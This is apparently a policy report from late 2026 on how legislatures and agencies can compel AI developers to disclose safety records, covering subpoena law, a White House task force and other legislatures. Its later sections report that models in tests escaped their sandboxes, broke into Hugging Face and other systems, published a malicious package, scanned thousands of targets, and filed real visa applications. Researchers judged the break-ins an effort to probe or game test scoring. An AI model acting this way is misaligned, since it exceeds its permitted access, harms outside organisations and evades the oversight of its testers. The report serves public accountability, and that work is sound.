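The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In mid-October it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to an Axios report relayed by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It planned to send demands to other organisations later. CBS News also wrote that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. That is probably a mistake, since companies that receive these demands give documents and testimony to the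 commission itself.

An investigation can affect safety decisions before it reaches a finding. Managers may spend more on safeguards once they know that an enforcement agency will read about the failures. They may also tell staff to put less in writing, or send every awkward discussion through the lawyers, which would make the company's records less useful, including to a later congressional inquiry. No public evidence yet shows how Anthropic or OpenAI has reacted.

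The FTC may end up with the most complete outside record of what safety staff told their managers before the summer's break-ins. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's AI task force.

### What the Super Intelligence Force can require

Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. It reports directly to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Congress has not given it power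 to inspect a developer, fine one or stop a release. Its main formal task is to send the president recommendations within 120 days, by some time in February 2027.

Its public statements have gone further than its legal powers. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and called this a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident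 reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

About a week later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). So for now, "mandatory" seems to mean that the White House expects a report and may act against a company that withholds one. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

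A company would be unwise to ignore such a warning, because the Force's members run agencies that do have legal powers. Ferguson's commission can issue subpoenas, and Michael's department awards contracts. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department imposed the June restrictions, attended the Force's meeting in November. The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement and is its main contact with the Force. At that task force's request, prosecutors should notify it before they seek charges in an AI case, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A legislator who wants to know the legal basis of a demand from the Force should ask which agency would enforce it and under which statute.

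The Force has put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials, but it is unfinished. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for handling incidents in mid-October. In the visa case, Anthropic informed the State Department and the Force, then published a report that left out the names of the affected systems. The State Department learned of the applications at least five weeks after the last one and about five months after the first. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), as of late November companies decided how, when and what to report.

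Congress does not appear to have a role in this process. Public descriptions of Michael's work mention reports to federal officials but not to any congressional committee. Lawmakers can request the reports, and some may get them informally, but the administration would decide what they see.

### Nvidia and the choice of a chief executive

The White House also tried to influence who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers depend on, and it apparently succeeded in November 2026. The dispute concerned the chip maker's leadership rather than a safety team, so it provides no direct evidence about how developers test their models.

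Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November after reports about his personal relationships, including one with a businesswoman suspected of spying for China. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the board had decided not to reinstate him. Five days later the directors voted unanimously to bring him back. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that the directors said information from government officials had convinced them his return posed no national-security risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration which officials had spoken to the board and what they had said.

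Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, which also reports that Vice President JD Vance had made the case for Huang to the board. Huang denies that the president pressured the directors. They had other reasons to change their minds, including an open letter with more than 200,000 signatures, and Trump said that the falling share price had made them easy to convince. Presidents like to take credit, so Trump's account doesn't prove that the government caused the reversal, but the board acknowledges the government's input and changed its decision very quickly.

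Two House committees questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs one of them, said Huang's most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The committees learned that the White House had given Huang guidance on his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful", and the committee received the memo. They also learned that he had been regularly deleting his messages, including those with the president. He promised to keep them in future. The committees had scheduled an interview with Nvidia's top lawyer for December 2, and they plan to release the transcript of Huang's interview.

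A chief executive can make the final decision on a release, as at OpenAI. A president who could persuade a developer's board to keep or replace the chief executive would therefore have some influence over the whole safety function, even without ever mentioning a model. As the deleted messages suggest, if the pressure comes by text message to a manager's phone, the safety team's files will contain no sign of it.

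### When the recipient has other interests

A legislature that relies on executive branch officials for information is in a weak position when those officials gain from an AI developer's success or embarrassment.

Michael's position is particularly awkward because he is designing the system through which Anthropic will report its models' misbehaviour, and he is a senior official of the department that has excluded Anthropic as a security risk. If Anthropic reports that Claude ignored an instruction, the Pentagon could use the report to defend the exclusion in court, so Anthropic has a reason to report as little as it can. By contrast, a serious incident involving a favoured supplier's model would embarrass officials who have told commanders to rely on that model, and they might prefer to deal with the incident quietly. Nobody has shown that Michael or his staff have misused a report, but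 Congress could not easily tell if they did.

Other officials promote the industry. Trump gave the Force the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Justice Department's task force is supposed to advise on proposals that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation". These are legitimate aims for a government, but they mean that an official who publicises a dangerous failure may make his own work harder. Ferguson has to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI for the FTC while the Force he helps to lead works with both companies to carry out the Accord.

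Political friendship is harder to measure. Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and Huang told the committees that the White House had solicited the donation and that he considered it an honour. *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets*, in The Straits Times, reports that lawmakers asked about the donation's timing because the administration later approved sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. The timing does not prove an exchange, but Nvidia signed the Accord, so the White House is now following up on the safety promises of a company whose chief executive the president says he helped to restore.

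Silence from the executive branch is therefore weak evidence to a legislature that nothing has gone wrong. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, could check how officials handle the reports, although a president can dismiss these inspectors. Sending the reports to a second recipient with different interests would also help, especially if the company had to notify both at once.

### Confidentiality and speed

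The administration argues that companies will share more if they can speak privately and without fear of punishment. Clayton has called for dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive", so that the government stays informed without holding developers back. A month before the November meeting, the Force had been warning companies of consequences. At the meeting, however, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying a Bloomberg report. They thought the existing grounds for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

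This argument is serious because an incident report may describe a software flaw that nobody has repaired, and publishing it would help attackers. Agencies may also need to act within hours. In the visa case, Clayton said, officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, which they could hardly have done through a congressional hearing. Protection from liability might also bring in reports that threats would not.

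Critics reply that the reports already don't arrive reliably. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. GovAI argues that existing rules do not ensure that anyone independent investigates an incident or that other developers learn from it. If agencies also promise leniency and keep the reports confidential, outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether a company has fixed the problem it reported.

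The critics seem right that the administration should explain its decisions to Congress, even if it is right to withhold the details from the public. An agency can keep a software flaw secret from attackers and still disclose it to a committee that can handle classified material. The need for speed may excuse an agency from explaining itself before it acts, but not for months afterwards. The five senators wrote their letter more than a month after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, and they still had to ask what standard the department had applied.

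## What can a legislature compel an AI developer to reveal?

The United States Congress can compel an AI developer to hand over nearly any record of its safety decisions, including a recommendation that managers overruled. A committee normally needs the majority party's support to use this power. If the company refuses, the committee also needs a court or the Justice Department to enforce the demand. Members of Congress therefore get most company information by simply asking for it.

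### From letter to subpoena

An inquiry usually begins with a letter that lists questions and sets a deadline. In September 2026, for example, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A company has no legal duty to answer, but silence looks bad and may lead to a subpoena. Its answer could also become public. The Senate Judiciary Committee released technology companies' replies to an inquiry it opened in April 2026, according to the law firm MoFo's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026).

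A careful letter also tells the company to preserve its records. Destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime, and managers who have received such a letter can't easily claim they didn't know about the inquiry.

Committee staff may then ask for a briefing. This is quick, but the company chooses who speaks and what they cover. In a transcribed interview, staff question one person and keep a full record. The witness attends voluntarily and usually takes no oath, although deliberately lying to the committee can still bring up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) says informal and voluntary methods like these make up most of a congressional investigation.

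A deposition is a sworn interview that a committee can compel a witness to attend by issuing a subpoena. In the 2025–26 Congress, every standing committee of the House except the Rules Committee can take depositions, and committee lawyers can run them without a member present. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that the two political parties get equal time, in rounds of up to 60 minutes each. If the witness's lawyer objects to a question, the chair decides whether the witness must answer, and only a committee member can appeal. Depositions suit safety staff better than public hearings do, because questioners have hours for technical detail and the witness isn't on television.

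A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. Some companies prefer to receive one, because a "friendly subpoena" gives a willing witness legal cover to hand over material that a contract or confidentiality rule would otherwise discourage them from sharing.

### Who can issue one

The power to investigate belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies. Each has delegated it to committees, whose rules determine whether the chair can issue a subpoena alone. Most House committees allow this, usually after the chair has notified or consulted the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Senate chairs usually need either the ranking member's consent or a committee vote. The Congressional Research Service identifies only two Senate chairs who can issue a subpoena after just notifying the ranking member: the chairs of the Committee on Homeland Security and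 Governmental Affairs and of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Homeland Security subcommittee sent September's letters to OpenAI. The subcommittee is a promising place to start an inquiry, but the special rule doesn't cover every subcommittee chair.

A minority party normally can't issue a subpoena because it chairs no committees and lacks the votes. In August, a group of House Democrats who wanted AI company leaders to testify had to ask the Republican Speaker in writing for a hearing, according to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*. Minority members can still write letters to companies and publish what they learn. In June, two Democratic senators asked energy companies for board materials, internal analyses and private communications with the administration.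 MoFo considers their letter a preview of what companies could face if Democrats won control of either chamber.

The minority party also has a few procedural rights. It can question witnesses in House depositions and call some of its own witnesses at House hearings, and senators can delay other business until they get an answer. An old statute lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request information from federal agencies. Agencies "shall" provide it, though it is unsettled whether a court would enforce this. The statute does not cover companies, so at best members could use it to get what a developer had already given an agency.

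### What the Supreme Court allows

A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, a requirement the Supreme Court has interpreted broadly. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Senate was investigating why the attorney general had not prosecuted people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal, and it subpoenaed the attorney general's brother, a private citizen. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that the Senate was putting the attorney general on trial. Because Congress could legislate about the Justice Department, the Court presumed that the Senate wanted the testimony for that purpose.

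*Watkins v. United States* (1957) can help a reluctant witness. John Watkins, a union organiser, told a House committee about his own past but refused to name people who had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. It also said Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure".

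In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group tried to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting its bank records. The Supreme Court refused to block the subpoena, holding that an investigation may run into "blind alleys" and does not need a predictable result, and that judges should not examine legislators' motives. A company therefore usually can't sue to stop a congressional subpoena. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply, risk contempt, and make its arguments when the committee tries to enforce the subpoena. Courts have been more willing to hear a challenge when the committee subpoenas a third party that holds the company's records. If a committee subpoenaed OpenAI's outside evaluator, OpenAI could sue the evaluator to prevent it from complying.

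A committee that wants an overruled safety recommendation should be able to meet these tests. Congress could require developers to report when they overrule such recommendations, and it could reasonably find out first how companies make those decisions. The committee should write down that purpose, confirm that its chamber has given it jurisdiction over the subject, and be ready to explain why each question matters. Its case would be weaker if it asked about a researcher's private life or said it wanted to prove a chief executive guilty of a crime.

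Companies may also cite *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Court set a stricter test. House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's banks and accounting firm for his personal financial records. The Court told judges to ask whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how heavily the demand would burden the president. The Court was concerned that Congress and the president, as political rivals, might use subpoenas to gain an advantage over each other.

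An AI developer is not a branch of government, so this reasoning does not apply to its own records. The Congressional Research Service finds no sign that the Court meant to change the rules for investigations that do not involve the president. However, the subpoenas in *Mazars* went to private companies, and the Court still applied a stricter test because the papers were the president's. If a committee asked a developer for its managers' messages with the president, the White House might argue that the same test applied.

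### If the company refuses

Congress can respond to a refusal through criminal contempt, a civil lawsuit or its own power of arrest. For criminal contempt, the committee reports the refusal and, in practice, the full House or Senate votes on it. The committee can lose at this stage. In 1971 a House committee voted 25 to 13 to cite the president of CBS for contempt after he withheld unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. The full House sent the matter back to the committee after several members objected that holding him in contempt would interfere with the press.

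If the chamber approves the citation, it goes to a federal prosecutor. Conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. Under the statute, the prosecutor has a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has claimed under presidents of both parties that it can decline. It is particularly unlikely to prosecute an official who refused to comply on the sitting president's instructions. A company can't count on the same protection, but the department still decides whether to prosecute. If a developer withheld messages because the White House had asked it to, the committee would need the department to prosecute conduct that another part of the executive branch had encouraged. Prosecutions for lying to Congress or obstructing it also depend on the Justice Department.

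Another weakness of criminal contempt is that a conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents. The threat of contempt may be more useful. In a 1990s investigation of the White House travel office, the disputed papers arrived on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

A civil lawsuit is a better way to get the documents, because a judge can order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it doesn't. The committee doesn't need the Justice Department to bring the case. A statute gives the federal district court in Washington authority over the Senate's lawsuits, including disputes with companies, though it excludes many disputes with executive branch officials. The House has no such statute. Courts have allowed its committees to sue, but the exact authority for those lawsuits is still open to challenge.

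A lawsuit to enforce a subpoena may be too slow, because a release decision like the one on Astra can be over in about a month. In October 2015 the Senate's investigations subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, and a judge did not order him to comply until August 2016. House subpoenas also expire when a Congress ends, every two years, so a company subpoenaed late in the term may be able to delay until then and avoid complying, unless the new House renews the demand.

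Finally, either chamber can order its Sergeant at Arms to arrest a witness and hold them until they comply or the Congress ends. This power, called inherent contempt, needs no prosecutor. Neither chamber seems to have used it since the 1930s, and critics have called it cumbersome and unseemly, but Senator Sam Ervin got results by threatening to use it during Watergate. A modern Congress would probably find it hard to jail the head of an AI company over a document, so the company might not believe the threat.

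A civil lawsuit is the best of these options for a committee that distrusts the administration, and the Senate has a firmer legal basis for suing than the House does.

### Which secrecy claims are legal bars?

A developer will probably give several reasons for withholding a safety record. Few of them legally prevent disclosure, although some are good reasons for the committee to read the material in private.

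Trade secrets belong in that second group. The Trade Secrets Act restricts federal employees from disclosing business secrets, but the Congressional Research Service finds no indication that Congress meant the act to apply to itself. In 1978 a federal appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving Exxon's trade secrets to Congress, trusting committees to handle them responsibly. That may not reassure a developer, because House committees can take confidential material in closed session and later release it, normally by majority vote. A company therefore has a legitimate interest in negotiating how a committee will store its training methods and who can read them.

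Attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, is more difficult. Committees generally say they can decide whether to honour it, because courts created the privilege and Congress's power to investigate comes from the Constitution. In *Mazars*, however, the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep such privileges. The remark did not bind lower courts, and later cases have not settled the matter. *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* (Atkinson, Das and Favre, 2026) describes one case in which a House committee kept its argument in reserve and another in which the judge declined to decide the question early.

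For now, the privilege gives a developer a strong negotiating position, and it might turn out to be a legal bar to compelled disclosure. Committees often accept a well-founded claim. A committee that doubts a claim can ask for a list of the withheld documents, with dates, authors and recipients. It should also ask for the underlying facts, because a test result does not become legal advice when someone emails it to a lawyer. Asking for the facts matters if managers have been sending awkward safety discussions through the legal department.

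The constitutional right against self-incrimination, by contrast, does limit what a legislature can compel, but only narrowly. A tester or chief executive can refuse to give testimony that might help convict them. The right doesn't cover the company itself or the contents of its existing business records. If the testimony is important enough, two-thirds of a committee can vote to seek a court order that makes the witness testify in exchange for immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using the testimony against them.

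A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a private contract and does not override a valid subpoena. It can still deter an employee from speaking voluntarily, since the company might sue or withhold money. A friendly subpoena helps by compelling testimony that the employee is already willing to give. Companies sometimes ask the committee itself to sign an NDA. Atkinson and colleagues list this among companies' possible tactics, along with redacting documents, offering written answers, and asking to review the committee's public statements in advance. These are all negotiating positions that a committee can decline.

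Classified material usually has to be handled in closed session, but classification can also block disclosure in practice. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although their staff do. Classification alone is probably not a legal ground for keeping information from Congress, but the executive branch claims the final say on whether a particular member needs to know something. If the Pentagon tells a developer it has under contract to withhold information, the developer can't safely ignore the instruction, and the committee has to negotiate with the administration.

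Developers should not be able to withhold most of their own test results by claiming that the results are classified. Under the executive order on classification, information can be classified only if it belongs to the federal government, comes from it or is under its control. A company's finding about its own model does not become classified just because it is alarming. Some nuclear weapons information has separate and stricter rules.

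Dangerous test results, such as the unknown software flaws that Astra found, can justify tight security even when they are not classified. But a committee doesn't need attack code to learn whether managers overruled a warning. It can let the company black out the technical method, or send cleared staff to read the report at the company's office. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in transport security, where the law lets officials keep sensitive details from the public but not from authorised committees.

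### The Government Accountability Office and records held elsewhere

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has technical staff and can spend months on one question, but its legal powers are mostly over federal agencies. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets GAO subpoena the records of a private party, such as an AI developer, only where a law or that party's own agreement already gives GAO access to them.

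GAO's 2024 study of how companies develop generative AI therefore relied on published literature and interviews with the companies. Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* lists the eight companies GAO interviewed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Companies can explain their usual process in interviews, but interviews are a poor way to find out whether managers ignored advice in a particular case.

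Federal contracts often let GAO examine records that relate directly to the contract. That access could help GAO study a model that a company supplies to the Pentagon, but it probably wouldn't cover records about the decision to release a model to the public. Congress could extend GAO's access to those records in a statute on frontier developers.

A committee can also ask for records that a regulator has already collected. The Federal Trade Commission's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The Exxon ruling suggests that the companies would struggle to stop the commission from sharing their answers with Congress. But the Justice Department says the executive branch needs to accommodate only requests made with a committee's authority, which excludes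 most requests from minority-party members.

California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). His office does not answer to the president, so it may be a useful second source, though Congress would find it harder to demand files from a state official than from a federal agency.

### How other legislatures compare

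Other legislatures can often ask for the same records as Congress but have less power to punish a refusal. The table compares them. For the city council, which has the smallest territory, "foreign" includes companies from other American states.

| Legislature | What it can demand | What happens after a refusal | Reach over a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Documents and sworn testimony | Prosecution, a civil lawsuit or, in theory, arrest | Good if the company has staff or records in the United States |
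| UK Commons select committee | Persons, papers and records | The House can declare a contempt and admonish the person; its older powers to fine and imprison are effectively disused | People and papers in the UK |
| European Parliament committee of inquiry | Documents from EU institutions and governments; it can only invite private witnesses | No penalty for a company, except that Parliament can withdraw its lobbyists' passes | By invitation only |
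| Australian parliamentary committee | Witnesses and documents | The House or Senate can fine a company up to A$25,000, or jail a person for up to six months | Weak unless the company has a presence in Australia |
| New York City Council committee | Testimony and papers related to the city's affairs or the council's powers | A state court can order compliance | Mainly companies with a presence in New York |

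The British committees' powers are weaker in practice than in law. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. When Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence in 2018, the Commons admonished him the following year but took no further action. But the UK has an advantage with Google DeepMind, because many of the company's staff work in London, where a committee could summon them.

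A European Parliament committee of inquiry investigates suspected breaches or poor administration of EU law. It would do better to ask the European Commission for its AI Office's files than to rely on a developer accepting an invitation. Parliament can also withdraw a company's lobbying passes, but this is a mild sanction. It withdrew Amazon's in 2024 after the company declined to attend committee meetings on its working conditions, which embarrassed Amazon but did not produce the testimony.

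Australian law sets clear penalties, but a fine of A$25,000 would mean little to a frontier developer. The law also may not reach foreign companies. In 2023 the Chinese messaging service WeChat refused to appear before a Senate committee on foreign interference, which could not compel it because the company had no legal presence in Australia.

A city council has a good claim to investigate how its own agencies use a model, or a danger the city has power to regulate. It would have more trouble showing why it needs the minutes of a meeting in San Francisco where a developer decided whether to release a model.

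The best-known case of a legislature getting a foreign technology company's secrets happened partly by luck. In 2018 a Commons committee was investigating disinformation and Facebook's use of personal data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to appear, and the committee could not compel him to while he was in California. That November its members learned that Ted Kramer, whose company Six4Three was suing Facebook in California, was in London. Through the lawsuit, Six4Three had obtained internal Facebook documents that a judge had ordered to be kept confidential.

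The committee's chair, Damian Collins, sent the Serjeant at Arms, a Commons official, to Kramer's hotel with an order to hand over the papers. When Kramer did not comply by the deadline, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. He later told the California court that he had panicked and copied files onto a USB drive.

On December 5 the committee published about 250 pages of documents, including emails, which showed that Facebook had let selected companies keep access to data about users' friends after restricting it for others. Facebook objected that its opponent in a lawsuit had chosen the documents and that they were misleading without context. That was a fair reason for caution, but the emails were real and the committee had no other way to get them.

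Parliament seized these papers from an American visitor, which gave it no new power over Facebook itself. The same method could work against an AI developer if a former employee or outside evaluator brought its documents to London, but it would put that person in a very difficult position, possibly forcing them to choose between a foreign court's order and Parliament's. A legislature can't plan its oversight around such visits.

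### A request for one overruled recommendation

Suppose a House committee hears that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised more testing before a release and that the chief executive approved the release anyway. This is a hypothetical case, but OpenAI's published procedure makes it possible to ask for specific documents. The committee could request:

1. The group's final recommendation on the named model, and every draft it circulated in the 30 days before.
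2. The Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report that the group had read, with attack methods blacked out.
3. The record of the final decision, including who made it, when, and for what reasons.
4. Whatever the board's Safety and Security Committee received about the disagreement, and the date it received it.
5. Messages about the recommendation between members of the group and the person who made the decision, over the same 30 days.
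6. Any communication in which a government official discussed the timing of the release or the model's safeguards.

The letter should go to OpenAI's chief executive, with copies to the chair of the Advisory Group and to Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. Kolter is a useful recipient because he does not sit on the corporation's board. Staff should interview the Advisory Group's chair before any junior tester, because the chair can explain the decision with less risk to their own career. If the company has not produced the documents within two or three weeks, the legislative committee's chair can issue a subpoena for the same list, which makes it harder for the company to claim surprise than if the list had changed.

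OpenAI might object that the request is too broad. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" on a subject, so a request about one model and one month should be narrow enough. The company might also object that lawyers attended the meetings. The committee can accept redactions of actual legal advice and still insist on the recommendation and the test results. On the sixth item, the White House may claim executive privilege, which protects some confidential government communications. That privilege belongs to the government, so the committee should ask the White House to make the claim in writing. A dispute over that item should not delay the other five.

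A more serious objection is that safety staff may write less candidly if they expect politicians to read their advice. This would harm both the company's safety work and later inquiries. The committee can reduce this risk by keeping junior employees' names confidential and publishing only its conclusion about how the decision was made.

OpenAI could also reply that no such document exists because the group's final recommendation supported the release. The drafts would then matter most in the request. The committee should ask the group's chair, under oath, who outside the group, if anyone, asked for a change before the final version.

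## What have legislatures learned from AI developers so far?

By early December 2026, legislators knew a lot about how AI models had broken into other companies' computers that summer, but very little about the safety staff whose job was to prevent it. Members of Congress had sent the developers dozens of questions, nearly all in letters that the developers could legally ignore. Only a handful of the questions were about who inside the company could have stopped the tests.

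### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards lowered for the test. The models were not supposed to have internet access. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, where they copied test answers from a live database, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI later said they had also got into accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

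On July 30 Anthropic published a review of 141,006 of its own test runs. It had found three incidents in which Claude reached the open internet and got into another organisation's systems. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and the package reached 15 real systems. In another, it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. Anthropic says it had told the models they were in a simulation. Meta disclosed a similar breach on August 5.

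All three developers had used the same testing contractor, Irregular. It told Reuters that the Anthropic and Meta incidents happened because someone had set up the test environment wrongly, not because a model had broken out of it. That explanation gives anyone monitoring safety staff reason to ask who checks a test environment before a dangerous test begins, and whether that person can refuse to let the test start.

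### The letters from Congress

On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Sam Altman for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they criticised OpenAI for apparently failing to detect the attack as it happened, but they included no numbered questions and set no deadline. A briefing leaves no public record unless someone chooses to make one, and neither Ogles nor Ramirez appears to have published what OpenAI told them, if anything.

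House Democrats were more specific in two letters they sent on August 10. Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California led 29 members in a letter to OpenAI, and a smaller group wrote to Anthropic (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). Both groups complained that the company they were writing to had not released its logs. The smaller group also asked why Anthropic's testing partner had failed to notice the incidents. The OpenAI letter, which Casar's office (2026) published, has 23 numbered questions and a deadline of August 24.

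Most of those 23 questions are about the models: when they got online, what they were after, what else they had broken into. Four come close to the internal safety function:

- Question 6 asks whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned of such an incident, and what the company did about it.
- Question 11 asks how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "on what date, and by whom", and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test.
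- Question 21 asks which rules decide when staff must take an incident to the company's leadership, and whether they followed those rules.
- Question 22 concerns a model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated high-risk for cybersecurity. According to the letter, OpenAI left out certain safeguards in its framework because the model could not act independently for long periods, while admitting that it had no robust test for that ability.

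The last of these questions is particularly good because it uses OpenAI's own statements to challenge a judgement that safety staff would have helped to make.

Two Senate inquiries followed on September 9. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee, sent OpenAI the 16 questions due on October 1. He also requested a wide range of documents, including some on its internal policies (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). By then OpenAI had published its own report on the breach. Hawley complained that it "redacted many important details" and called the company reckless for continuing the tests after researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue.

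The other inquiry came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who gave OpenAI until September 24 to answer seven questions. Blumenthal (2026) asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what role it had played in the investigation. He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations, and requested copies of those recommendations.

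This question comes closer than any other in these letters to addressing the safety function's authority, but its wording makes it easy for OpenAI to avoid a full answer. It refers only to the committee's recommendations, although since October 2025 the committee has also been able to require safety measures and halt releases. If the committee never made a recommendation about the tests, OpenAI could truthfully reply that it had rejected none. The question also leaves out the Safety Advisory Group, whose advice managers can overrule.

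The Ogles–Ramirez, Casar and Blumenthal letters to OpenAI contain no questions about how many people did safety testing, how much computing power they had, or whether either figure had fallen. By the time Blumenthal wrote, the press had reported that OpenAI had divided up its Preparedness team, but his letter does not mention the change.

### A letter to the safety committee's chair

Three months earlier, members of Congress had written directly to Zico Kolter, who chairs that committee. The June 4 letter from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and 34 colleagues also went to Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility. The members were alarmed by reports linking ChatGPT and Gemini to shootings and suicides, and they asked for a staff-level briefing and four written answers by June 18 (Foushee's office, 2026).

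The letter opens "Dear executives". King is an executive, but Kolter oversees OpenAI from the nonprofit's board. The four questions would suit a company's legal or product department. They cover past investigations, data collected from minors, tests before release, and safeguards for users who talk about harming themselves or others.

The members could usefully have asked Kolter about one case in the letter. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, an automated system flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not share them with the police. The members asked for the company's policy on notifying the police, but not who had set it or whether Kolter's committee had ever reviewed it. Kolter had testified in Musk's lawsuit a few weeks earlier, and a member who had followed that testimony could also have asked which models the committee had wanted to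 delay, and why.

### What came back

MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, published within days of the August letters' arrival, noted that neither Altman nor Dario Amodei had publicly responded to them. OpenAI published its report on the breach on August 26, two days after Casar's deadline. When the September inquiries arrived, company spokesperson Nate Evans referred to that report, telling the Associated Press, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

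None of the letter writers appears to have published a reply. The companies may have answered in private, since members of Congress do not have to release what they receive. A company's public report is a poor substitute for a reply, because the company decides which questions the report covers. The penalties for lying to Congress also probably do not apply to a public report unless the company submits it to a committee as its answer.

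Public sources at least partly answer some of Casar's questions. OpenAI addressed question 19, on whether it had paused training, by describing its summer pauses in its September account of Astra. In question 12, Casar asked why the agents attacked Hugging Face and repeated both companies' statements that the agents wanted to cheat on the test. The outside researchers who later examined the agents' messages concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

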